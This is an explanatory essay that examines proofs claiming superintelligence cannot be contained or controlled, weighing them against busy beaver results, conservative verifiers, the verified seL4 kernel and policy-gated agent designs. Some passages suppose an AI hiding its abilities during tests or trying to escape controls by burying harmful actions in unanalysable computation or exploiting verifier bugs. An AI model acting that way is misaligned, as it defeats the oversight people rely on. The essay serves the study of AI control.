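Christian Goldbach raised the question in a letter to Leonhard Euler in 1742. Mathematicians have confirmed the conjecture for numbers up to more than a million million million, according to The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture*. Experts who tested this program in a box would see only harmless arithmetic at least that far, and no amount of further watching could prove it harmless. Harm would still have to return TRUE or FALSE. TRUE would mean that a counterexample exists, and FALSE would mean that the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved in almost three centuries.

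The search program is small enough to write out as a Turing machine. In 2016, Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that his student Adam Yedidia had built a 4,888-state version, along with a 5,372-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. The second machine almost certainly never stops, because several proof checkers have accepted a proof of the hypothesis, described in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

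### What the corollary requires

Theorem 1 concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2, which states that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine can run on, and that R's language contains at least one operation HarmHumans(). Corollary 3 then states that the containment problem is incomputable. By this they mean that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

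Under Assumption 2, the superintelligence can run any T and can harm people. The assumption does not state that it would run T and then harm people, as HaltHarm does, and a machine that can do both may have a program that never harms anyone. The corollary is therefore about judging an arbitrary R and does not show that any particular R is impossible to judge.

The proof needs three requirements:

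- **R ranges over all programs.** Harm has to judge HaltHarm with every possible T, including machines that nobody would ever build.
- **Control must allow every harmless run.** If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a Control that blocks the Goldbach program has failed, although it has kept everyone safe.
- **No error is tolerated.** A single wrong answer, about any program on any input, disqualifies Harm.

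Control also has to decide before the program runs. A monitor that watched HaltHarm as it ran and blocked only the call to HarmHumans() would not need to know whether T halts, but it would need to recognise the harmful act when it happened.

### "Total" containment

The proof is the same in both versions, but the wording around it changed. In 2016 the central section was headed "Containment is incomputable". In 2021 the heading and the abstract referred to "total containment", a narrower claim. The title stayed the same. Alfonseca and colleagues also strengthened the abstract by changing their description of the simulations needed for strict containment from theoretically and practically "infeasible" to "impossible".

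The 2021 version adds a passage on approximate solutions, which compares containment to verifying source code, another undecidable problem of practical importance. Researchers have made progress on verification by accepting approximate answers. In the best case, Alfonseca and colleagues write, people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is a large concession, because if people could make the error rate as small as they liked, containment would be a hard engineering problem rather than an impossible one. The paper gives no method for reducing the error rate this way, and it does not distinguish missed harms from false alarms, although a conservative verifier makes only false alarms.

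Both versions concede, in similar terms, that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People use their phones anyway because they are "confident, for all practical purposes", that this is not one of the troublesome cases. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn. But they add that computability theory "cannot answer this question", so by their own account the theorem leaves open whether a superintelligence could be safe in practice.

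They don't think formal verification solves the problem, because they consider it limited to restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. A Turing-complete language does not in itself prevent verification, since people can prove that a sorting program written in one is correct. The input is a more serious problem, because a proof about a machine's effects on the world needs a model of the world.

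### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper also claims that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Alfonseca and colleagues derive this from Rice's theorem, which they state as covering any property that some Turing machines have and others lack. They omit the condition that the property must be semantic, meaning that it depends only on what a program computes.

Superintelligence may not meet that condition, because speed matters to intelligence. Two programs can give identical answers, one in a second and the other in a billion years, and few people would call the second one superintelligent. A test with a time limit is decidable. For example, an evaluator can give a program a thousand hard problems with checkable answers, allow an hour for each, and count how many it solves.

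Even under a purely semantic definition of superintelligence, Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that can tell, for every possible program, whether it is superintelligent. People could still recognise a particular superintelligence from what it does, as chess players recognised Deep Blue's strength from its games. A system might hide its abilities during tests, which would be a serious problem, but not one that depends on Rice's theorem.

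*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent across a broad range of tasks. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a measure of performance, and limits on the agent's computing power, memory and time. Under this definition, whether an agent qualifies depends only on its behaviour. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no algorithm can correctly certify, for every agent, whether that agent is an AGI. An agent could not contain such an algorithm either, so Majumdar also rules out reliable self-certification. This second result applies to a procedure that judges all agents, and does not rule out one agent establishing something about itself.

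The proof fails for an agent with a fixed budget. The textbook proof of Rice's theorem builds a program that runs an arbitrary computation, which may never end, before it shows the property in question, and a fixed budget rules out a computation of unlimited length. If the probabilities of the tasks are computable and every task ends within a known time, a certifier can simulate the agent on one task after another until the remaining tasks are too improbable to matter. This gives the agent's average score to any desired accuracy, so the certifier can decide whether the agent passes unless the score is exactly the pass mark. A stricter condition, such as never failing on any of infinitely many tasks, can be undecidable even for programs with a time limit, as Englert and colleagues showed with their railway software, but Majumdar's theorem would need a separate proof of that kind.

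### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues convey how hard containment would be in practice by comparing it with a problem about very small machines, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most nonblank symbols on its tape among all machines with n states and two symbols that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. Researchers also study S(n), the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping, which is 6 for two states.

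Anyone who knew S(n) could determine whether any n-state machine stops when it starts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps. If it had not stopped by then, it never would. Since one can build any input into a machine by adding states, an algorithm that calculated S(n) for every n would decide the halting problem. No such algorithm exists, but each single value is a definite number that people may be able to find. The 2021 version likewise explains that the problem may be decidable for a given n, but that the algorithm has to grow more complex without limit as n increases.

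When the paper appeared, mathematicians had solved the busy beaver problem only for machines with up to four states. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had discovered the longest-running five-state machine known to halt in 1989. It stops after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out that these machines are far simpler than the AI in daily use, and thought it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligence for harm is harder than checking whether these machines halt.

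An online collaboration has since settled the five-state case. Mill (2024), in *BusyBeaver(5) is 47,176,870*, quotes the announcement, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the proof, which they checked with Coq (now called Rocq). The proof covers 181,385,789 machines and establishes whether each one stops. None of those that stop takes more than 47,176,870 steps, so the 1989 machine's record is final. This was the first new value in over 40 years and the first to be formally verified. The Symposium on Theory of Computing, a major computer science conference, accepted the paper for 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

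The result is compatible with undecidability, because a finite list of answers can cover a finite number of machines. But it weakens the comparison with AI, since people worked out whether each machine halts in a class that the paper had used as an example of difficulty. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a machine with a million states that moves right a million times and then stops is trivial to check. Finding a busy beaver means dealing with the hardest machines of a given size, whereas a safety inspector has one system to examine, and its designers may have tried to make it easy to check.

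The six-state case is much harder. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that it has been known since June 2024 to include a machine called Antihydra, and that whether this machine halts depends on a question similar to the Collatz conjecture. Nobody can find S(6) without answering that question.

The records also show how long a machine can run before it stops. The six-state record that Alfonseca and colleagues cited was over 10^36,534 steps. A later machine, the subject of *Thoughts on the new champion*, ran for more than 10↑↑15 steps, which is a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a contributor known as mxdys set a new record in June 2025 and broke it nine days later. The current champion runs for more than 2↑↑2↑↑2↑↑10 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025). The rightmost part, 2↑↑10, is a tower of ten 2s. Its value is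 the height of a second tower of 2s, whose value is the height of a third.

If this champion replaces T, HaltHarm is certain to harm people eventually, so Harm must return TRUE. Yet no physical computer could ever reach the harmful step. The paper's definition of harm has no time limit, so it does not distinguish this program from one that would do harm tomorrow.

People can also learn a lot about a machine without learning whether it stops. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a system based on Google's Gemini model that found new rules for 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean. Each rule covers many steps of a machine's run at once, but it is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines ever stops.

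### Machines that set theory cannot settle

The usual axioms of mathematics, those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), are strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics but cannot settle whether some machines ever stop. Consider a machine that goes through every proof in ZF and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. It stops only if ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. If ZF also proves no falsehoods about programs, it cannot prove that the machine stops either.

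Aaronson's 2016 announcement included the first explicit Turing machine whose behaviour the axioms cannot settle, under reasonable assumptions about their consistency. It had 7,918 states, and its design relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Later machines search for a contradiction in ZF directly and are much smaller. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records these steps, among others:

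| Date | States |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | 745 |
| August 2025 | 432 |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 |

The last three have formal proofs in Rocq, and the people who found the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT. From 215 states upwards, ZF cannot prove any value of the busy beaver function. The true threshold may be far lower, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20. It is at least 6, because the five-state proof works within ZF. Adding the axiom of choice, which mathematicians usually include, makes no difference.

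With the 215-state machine as T, HaltHarm harms people only if ZF set theory is inconsistent. Few mathematicians expect an inconsistency, and a stronger theory can prove that there is none. A verifier that required a proof from ZF would still have to block the program. Blocking it would do no harm, since nobody needs it, but if the program is harmless, blocking it counts as a failure under the paper's definition of Control.

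### The press release

The journal version drew a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, and publicity that went further than the paper. Cebrian and Rahwan worked at an institute of the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. The society's press release was headlined *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which covers every kind of control, and its text describes controlling a superintelligent AI as "fundamentally impossible".

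The theorem concerns a single algorithm that correctly decides, for every program, whether to let it run. The release includes this point only near the end, and it leaves out the word "total", the passage on approximate solutions and the comparison with smartphones. It acknowledges that people could disconnect a system from the internet and all other devices, but objects that this would make the system less useful. The paper also accepts that isolation is possible, which the headline does not convey.

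Rahwan's explanation in the release does not match the proof either. He warned that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, leaving people unsure whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. A program can remove that doubt by displaying its verdict before it stops. The difficulty in the proof is that any such algorithm must, for some programs, either give a wrong answer or never answer, and people waiting for a verdict may have no way to tell whether one will come.

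## The objection that the proofs assume a universal verifier and prove too much

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a short rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, on 25 February 2021, the month after the containment proof appeared in a journal. CSER researchers had seen popular summaries that took the proof to mean nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. If that were true, they wrote, people would have to move resources out of formal verification and AI safety research.

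CSER accepts the theorem but denies that it has this implication. It argues that developers need to judge the system they are building, not every possible program, and that the impossibility argument would count against all software, including programs that people have proved correct.

### The response from Cambridge

CSER traces the core of the argument to Rice's work of 1953 and restates it with a two-line version of HaltHarm. It then considers a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Anyone who reads this program knows what it will do. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a procedure that works for arbitrary programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Every day, engineers predict some of the consequences of running a specific piece of code, and they can write the code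 in a way that makes this easier.

The analogy is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone will find a proof that a particular AI is safe. Mathematicians have found a proof of Pythagoras' theorem but not of Goldbach's conjecture, and a claim about an AI's safety could resemble either.

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that developers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a superintelligence would presumably choose subroutines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". CSER answers that people can carry out any program by hand, yet they act for reasons, and we hardly call them unpredictable in principle.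 The comparison is not very reassuring about safety, because people do a lot of harm. But CSER is right that the ability to run any program does not determine which programs a system will run.

Yampolskiy made a similar point six months before CSER did, although he argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable. In *On Controllability of AI*, he wrote that Alfonseca and colleagues prove the containment problem unsolvable, "but only for arbitrary programs".

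### The same objection on internet forums

An argument proves too much if it would also establish something plainly false. One of CSER's co-authors used this phrase in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source*, about whether one AI could learn how another makes decisions by reading its code. The co-author wrote that such reasoning implies "we cannot show any properties whatsoever of any program", which is clearly false. Another commenter gave the example of Coq and Idris, programming languages whose automatic checks can guarantee that a program halts. (Idris does this only for code that the programmer asks it to check for halting.)

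The LessWrong essay *Design implement and verify* claims that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether an AI is friendly. A commenter replied that the same is true of the property "adds 2 numbers", and described a program that takes two numbers, a and b, and runs some Turing machine T for a steps. If T has stopped by then, the program outputs a + b − 1, and otherwise it outputs a + b. The program adds correctly for all inputs if and only if T runs forever.

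If T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, this program will give the right sum in any test people can feasibly run, but nobody knows whether it is always right. Manufacturers can still build calculators, because they need only one program that adds and can choose a simple one.

The essay anticipated this reply. It granted that Rice's theorem seems to rule out all useful software, but explained that programmers avoid the problem by developing a program together with an understanding of why it works. The essay and the reply therefore agree about ordinary code but disagree about large neural networks.

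The blog post *A general-purpose program to verify software functionality is undecidable* (2024) draws the same distinction in support of provably safe AI. It notes that special-purpose verifiers may exist even though a general-purpose one cannot, and that proposals to build only AI that has been proven safe rely on special-purpose proofs.

### The proof with "prints hello" in place of "harms humans"

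The containment proof works just as well for a harmless act.

1. Suppose that a program Hello always stops and correctly reports, for every program R and input D, whether R prints "hello" when it runs on D.
2. Write a program HaltHello, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I. It runs T on I and, if that run ends, prints "hello". Running T prints nothing, because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape.
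3. Take any T and I, and compute Hello(HaltHello, (T, I)).
4. If T stops on I, the answer is "yes". If T never stops on I, the answer is "no".
5. The answer therefore reveals whether T stops on I. No algorithm can do that for every T and I, so Hello does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence can run any program and can carry out an operation that harms humans. A web browser meets similar conditions, because it can run any program in JavaScript, a Turing-complete language, and can print "hello". So do many text editors, which can run macros. By the same reasoning, stopping browsers from printing "hello" is an incomputable problem, and browsers cannot be contained.

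Only the last clause of the parody is false. Unplugging the printer stops a browser from printing "hello" on paper, even though no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it prints "hello".

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reproduces the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which works the same way whether the property being checked is dangerous or harmless.

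A defender can reply that a superintelligence might kill everyone, while an unwanted "hello" does no damage. That difference justifies demanding more evidence about AI than about browsers, but the theorem applies equally to both, so it cannot be the reason to treat them differently. Alfonseca and colleagues come close to accepting this when they concede that smartphone apps also lack a safety proof and that people sensibly use them anyway. They argue that AI is different because it can learn and the world it acts in is complex, and that argument would be just as strong if halting were decidable.

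Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the universal claim itself. He finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being moral or contained, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. His result does not make a universal verifier possible for harm as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because they proved their main theorem by direct reduction from the halting problem, without Rice's theorem.

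### Exact control and safe control

In the containment paper, Control must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem shows only that no program can do both. Safety requires blocking every harmful run, but how many harmless runs Control needs to allow depends on how useful people want the system to be.

Haider, who defends the impossibility of containment, defines complete control as "full predictability of AI actions and total adherence to safety requirements" and argues that it is unattainable. But a system can adhere to a requirement without being predictable, as a correct sorting program does, so total adherence may be possible even if full predictability is not.

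### A worked conservative verifier

A conservative verifier does not have to allow every harmless run. A simple one can check a program R on an input D against a limit of 1,000 steps and a list of permitted operations. The list might contain arithmetic, storing numbers in the program's own memory, and displaying a number.

1. Simulate R on D for at most 1,000 steps, without carrying out any operation that affects the outside world.
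2. If R tries to use an operation that is not on the list, reject it.
3. If R has not stopped after 1,000 steps, reject it.
4. If R has stopped and used only listed operations, approve it.

The verifier always finishes because it never simulates more than 1,000 steps. If no combination of the listed operations can harm anyone, the verifier never approves a harmful run.

The table shows its verdicts on some examples, including the containment proof's program HaltHarm, which runs a machine T and then harms people.

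| Program | Does it do harm? | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two numbers and displays the sum | No | Approves | Stops in time and uses only listed operations |
| HaltHarm, where T stops after 10 steps | Yes | Rejects | Tries to use the harmful operation |
| HaltHarm, where T stops after a million steps | Yes | Rejects | Still running at the limit |
| HaltHarm, where T is the Goldbach search | Nobody knows | Rejects | Still running at the limit |
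| HaltHarm, where T is an endless loop | No | Rejects | Still running at the limit |
| Sorts a thousand numbers | No | Rejects | May need 499,500 comparisons |
| Counts upwards on a display until someone switches it off | No | Rejects | Never stops |
| Saves a copy of a photograph | No | Rejects | Saving files is not on the list |

The last four rejections are mistakes. The verifier handles every version of HaltHarm safely because it does not check whether T stops. But it also rejects sorting and saving files, which people need.

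Designers can reduce the number of mistakes. In a language where programs cannot write new instructions for themselves, a second verifier could scan a program's text and approve it if it contains only operations on a set list, however long the program runs. This verifier approves the sorting program and the counter. It is safe only if the listed operations are harmless however often a program repeats them. Displaying a number may meet that condition, but delivering one unit of a drug from a pump does not.

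The second verifier rejects a harmless program that contains a forbidden operation in a branch it can never reach, such as one that begins "if 1 = 2". The first verifier approves that program if it stops in time. Approving every program that either verifier approves lets through more programs than using one alone, and is safe if both verifiers are. Allowing programs to save files would admit the photo program, but someone would then have to show that no program can do harm by saving files. No series of such improvements will produce a universal verifier.

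The first verifier checks only one input at a time. Covering all inputs is also decidable, because a program that reads one bit per step can read at most 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. This leaves up to 2^1000 cases, far too many to try, so practical tools analyze the program's text.

### A verified operating system kernel

The toy verifier approves only trivial programs, but people have proved properties of much more useful ones. The kernel of an operating system is the part that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. *seL4* reports a proof about a kernel of the same name, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The proof shows that the C code meets a precise specification of what the kernel should do, assuming that the compiler, assembler, boot code and hardware are correct.

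Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the first version of the proof used 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C. A proof assistant checked all of it. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now lists 1.3 million lines of proof, some of which extend the result from the C code to the binary that the machine runs. The developers themselves report no violation of a verified property since they completed the first proof in 2009, but anyone can inspect the proofs.

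C is Turing-complete, apart from limits on memory, and Rice's theorem applies to the set of all C programs. The theorem did not prevent the seL4 proof, because the researchers designed one kernel and its proof together. Heiser (2026) puts seL4 at 10,000 to 12,000 lines. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes Kit, the first kernel whose program researchers verified directly, which had only about 300 lines of machine code. Heiser also reports that seL4 sets the benchmark for performance among kernels of its type, so the proof did not require a slow design.

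seL4 refutes the claim that undecidability rules out useful programs with proven properties. It does not show that a proof about an advanced AI is feasible, because a kernel is small and has a job that engineers can describe exactly. Defenders of the impossibility arguments have four replies to the objection, and most of them turn on this difference.

### A general system can be asked to run any program

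CSER's suggestion that an AI need not run arbitrary subroutines is hard to apply to current systems. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes common AI agents that run in general-purpose languages and can use commands that start other programs. An assistant that could not run code would be much less useful to programmers and scientists.

The containment proof also uses a single program, HaltHarm, and changes only its input, the pair of T and I. Suppose a single AI obeys every instruction, including "run this program and, if it ends, release the toxin". No algorithm can decide, for every such instruction, whether the AI will release the toxin. Replying that developers only have to judge one system is therefore not enough, because one system can receive infinitely many inputs.

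Developers can instead ask whether any instruction would make the system release the toxin. For this AI the answer is yes, because the instruction could contain a program that halts immediately. The developers should not deploy it, and they can know this without solving the halting problem. In general, any system that does harm whenever the program it is given halts will do harm on some inputs, so it is unsafe.

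A safer system could run any program while limiting its effects on the outside world. According to seL4's *Verification*, the kernel enforces security boundaries that let critical applications run alongside untrusted ones. The kernel can keep an untrusted program out of another program's memory without predicting what the untrusted program will compute. A computer running seL4 can therefore execute arbitrary code and still have proven properties.

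McCann proposes a similar design for AI agents. A program can compute anything but cannot act directly. To act, it produces an "intent", a short description of the proposed action, such as refunding a certain amount to a certain customer. A separate component compares the intent with a policy and allows it, denies it or refers it to someone with authority. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever contact an unapproved service, but it is easy to check whether a particular request names an approved one. McCann, who verified key properties of the model in Rocq, acknowledges that such questions about finite data are trivial to decide. It is harder to ensure that programs have no other way to act.

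These designs answer the reply as far as computability is concerned, but they protect people only from actions that the policy forbids. An agent limited to $100 per refund could issue a thousand $99 refunds unless the policy also accounts for earlier refunds. It could also send a permitted email containing a damaging lie. To prevent this, someone has to write a policy that recognises harmful messages, and making the policy decidable does not ensure that it does this well.

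### Restricted classes may be too weak

Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that verifying only restricted classes of programs "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence", because solving problems such as epidemics and poverty requires a more general system.

The labor and cost of verification support them. Estimates for verifying seL4 range from 12 to 25 person-years, depending partly on what they include. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper about an operating system built on seL4, gives the lowest estimate and puts the cost at about $350 per line of code, or about $3 million for 8,500 lines, which it calls too expensive for most systems. It also reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

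One remedy is to divide a system into modules with simple specifications and verify each one separately. Ten modules, each with a specification as long as seL4's, would then take about ten times as much work as verifying seL4, instead of a hundred times. The paper's operating system uses this approach. AI may also reduce the work, since the seL4 figures are for handwritten proofs and AI systems now write formal proofs. Neither remedy helps with a goal such as ending poverty, which has no formal specification.

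Designers can often restrict a system's actions without restricting its computation, as in McCann's model. This works well if people can check the results, as they can with formal proofs. But if a system designs a vaccine behind a verified boundary, people still have to decide whether to use the vaccine, and no program can currently certify from the design alone that it is safe. Clinical trials can provide strong evidence of safety but not a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore wrong about restricted systems in general, but their doubt remains serious for work whose results nobody can check formally.

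### A capable adversary may look for the hard cases

CSER writes that making a program unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort", and the LessWrong commenter thinks that verifiers would fail only on contrived programs. This generally holds for software whose programmers want it to work, but an AI trying to escape its controls might make that effort. It could hide a harmful action behind a computation that nobody can analyse, much as virus writers disguise their code. A verifier's low failure rate on ordinary software would then be poor evidence of safety.

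The reply is strong against a verifier that approves programs it fails to analyse, but much weaker against a conservative verifier, which rejects them. In the worked example, a conservative verifier rejects HaltHarm if an AI submits it with an extremely difficult T, so making the program harder to analyse cannot help it get approved.

An adversary can still look for bugs in the verifier or for harmful actions that the rules permit. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed two proof checkers in July 2026 exploited bugs in the checkers. If the AI submits only programs that the verifier rejects, people are safe from those programs but get no benefit from the system, and they may be tempted to relax the rules. An adversary therefore makes verification harder, but no theorem shows that the bugs, bad rules and impatience it exploits are unavoidable.

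### Learned networks are not written to be provable

The seL4 researchers wrote their kernel so that they could prove things about it. Developers of neural networks instead adjust billions of numbers until the network does well in training, and nobody writes down why it works. *Design implement and verify* concludes that there is no point in verifying an "arbitrarily complex, opaque blob" after it is finished, and argues that design, implementation and verification have to develop together. A company that trains a new network every few months would also need a method that works for whatever its training produces, because a proof about one network would not be enough.

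The commenter answers that large neural networks are not arbitrary programs and have "all sorts of structure to use". A standard network that processes an input once performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always stops. If its inputs have a fixed size and number of digits, there are finitely many possible inputs, and one can in principle check any decidable property of its outputs by trying them all. A method for verifying all networks of a given size would therefore not be a universal verifier, and it could also reject networks it could not analyze.

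But there are too many cases to check one by one. A network that takes a thousand eight-bit numbers has 2^8000 possible inputs, so a practical proof would have to use the network's structure. The guarantee that the network stops also applies only to a single pass. A system that feeds its outputs back in as inputs, with no limit on memory or time, may be able to carry out arbitrary computations.

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by proving a property of the ordinary code around the network, such as the final step that capped the drug pump's doses. This works for properties that simple code can enforce, but a cap does not ensure that the patient needed the drug. Verifying an opaque network's judgement after training is probably extremely hard, as the essay argues, but this is a claim about what people can currently do, and Rice's theorem does not establish it.

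### Finding a proof and defining harm

The objection shows that undecidability does not make safe AI impossible, but it leaves open whether anyone can prove a particular advanced system safe. In its response, CSER argues only against impossibility in principle, and it warns that programs can be complex and have unintended consequences, which it calls "a great potential source of risk".

A proof also needs a precise statement of what the system must not do. Trustworthy Systems, explaining its work on seL4, warns customers that even with a proof, "you might have meant something you didn't say". Engineers can reduce this risk for a kernel by comparing the specification with what they want the kernel to do, but the group acknowledges that users may still expect things the proven properties do not cover.

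The risk is greater when the specification has to describe harm to people. Fox separates three problems: agreeing on what people want from intelligent machines, stating it precisely enough for a machine to interpret, and making sure that the machine does it. The computability arguments concern only the third. On the second, Fox quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote that "everything is vague to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise. Fox suggests that machines might instead learn what people want, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed. People could then avoid having to write a definition of harm, but a proof of safety would have to show that the machine had learned the right definition, without a written one to compare it with.

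## The general case that advanced AI is uncontrollable, 2020 to 2024

The containment proof covers only the task of deciding in advance whether a program will do harm. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. In the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) asked how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence" and concluded that it cannot.

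Yampolskiy analyses what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself into more capable versions. He reasons that a solution for this case would also work for easier ones. However, a proof that nobody can control such a system would leave the easier cases open. He agrees that people can fully control very simple programs, but he expects that we will eventually have to face the hardest case as technology advances.

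### Four kinds of control

Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Yampolskiy uses this order to distinguish four kinds of control:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
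| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Each step down the table shifts more decisions from the passenger to the car. Yampolskiy claims that no kind of control provides both complete control and complete safety.

Explicit control is unsafe because the car carries out dangerous orders, including malicious ones. This is correct, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence, because anyone who can make a machine do anything at all can make it do harm, including the driver of an ordinary car.

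Under delegated control, people give up control by definition, and Yampolskiy argues that this is also unsafe. He criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H0 and the improved version H10000000. He expects their values to differ so much that H0 would reject what H10000000 wants, so the AI would have to impose those values on people or replace them. He adds that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful. But an AI could share our goals and know more about how to achieve them, just as a doctor shares a patient's wish to recover and knows more about how to do it.

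Yampolskiy offers no separate proof against implicit and aligned control. He describes them as compromises between the extremes, each of which trades some control for some safety and guarantees neither. This shows that they fall short of complete control, but people often want less than that. A lift lets passengers choose the floor but keeps its doors shut between floors. Passengers lose an option they don't need and are safer for it. Yampolskiy himself allows for a balance at which a system with limited capability is "very beneficial" and presents only a limited risk.

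### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy's formal argument against explicit control is a paradox that he models on Gödel's proof and on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." It works most clearly if the order refers to itself:

1. Suppose that an AI carries out every order it receives.
2. Give it the order "Disobey this order."
3. If the AI carries out the order, it disobeys it, so it has not carried it out.
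4. If the AI does not carry out the order, it has done what the order demands, so it has carried it out.
5. Both cases are contradictory, so no AI carries out every order.

The self-reference is essential. If someone tells a car to stay parked and then says "Disobey!", the car can take the second order to refer to the first and comply by driving off.

The argument is valid, but none of its steps involves intelligence, so it applies equally to a soldier, a dog or a voice-operated lamp. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge this in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). They write that the proof holds "under degenerate conditions" and would also rule out explicit control over humans and even over oneself. They call this counter-intuitive and ask for more research into what explicit control assumes.

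Yampolskiy distinguishes his paradox from an order that is merely impossible, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The two orders fail for different reasons, but no system could comply with either. A reasonable definition of control would therefore require a system to carry out only orders that some system could carry out, and the paradox does not show that this kind of control is impossible.

A designer can also exclude the paradox by limiting the orders a system accepts. A car that accepts only "stop", "go", "left" and "right" cannot receive the order "Disobey!" In a richer language it may be hard to recognise every contradictory order, but a cautious system can refuse any order it cannot interpret and stay where it is. It then fails to carry out some legitimate orders, much as a conservative verifier rejects some safe programs, but the paradox gives no reason to think the refusal is dangerous.

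### Whether separate limits add up

Most of Yampolskiy's paper collects limits from other fields, including control theory, economics, ethics and physics. He says that if controlling AI requires solving a sub-problem known to be unsolvable, then controlling AI is impossible. This is a valid reduction. He infers that a solution to the control problem would mean that several established theorems are wrong. To support this, he has to show that safe control requires what each theorem rules out, but he mostly quotes the theorems without showing it.

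In control theory, a system is controllable if some signal can move it into any of its possible configurations. A system that no signal can move into a dangerous configuration is uncontrollable in this sense, and its designers may have made it that way on purpose.

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes. Suppose a disturbance can take eight forms, and each leads to a different outcome if the regulator's response stays the same. A regulator with only two responses can at best reduce the number of possible outcomes to four, which is enough if all four are safe.

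Yampolskiy also uses a theorem of Conant and Ashby to argue that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they would need a model of it and cannot have one. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the theorem is about the simplest of the optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

Some of the theorems concern fairness. Suppose a lender's software flags likely defaulters in two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will default. In both groups it flags 80 percent of the future defaulters and 10 percent of everyone else. Of the people it flags, 89 percent in the first group will default, compared with 67 percent in the second. An imperfect predictor cannot equalise both error rates across the groups and also ensure that flagged people are equally likely to default in each, unless the groups default at the same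 rate. This is an important limit on fair lending, but it doesn't make the software harder to control.

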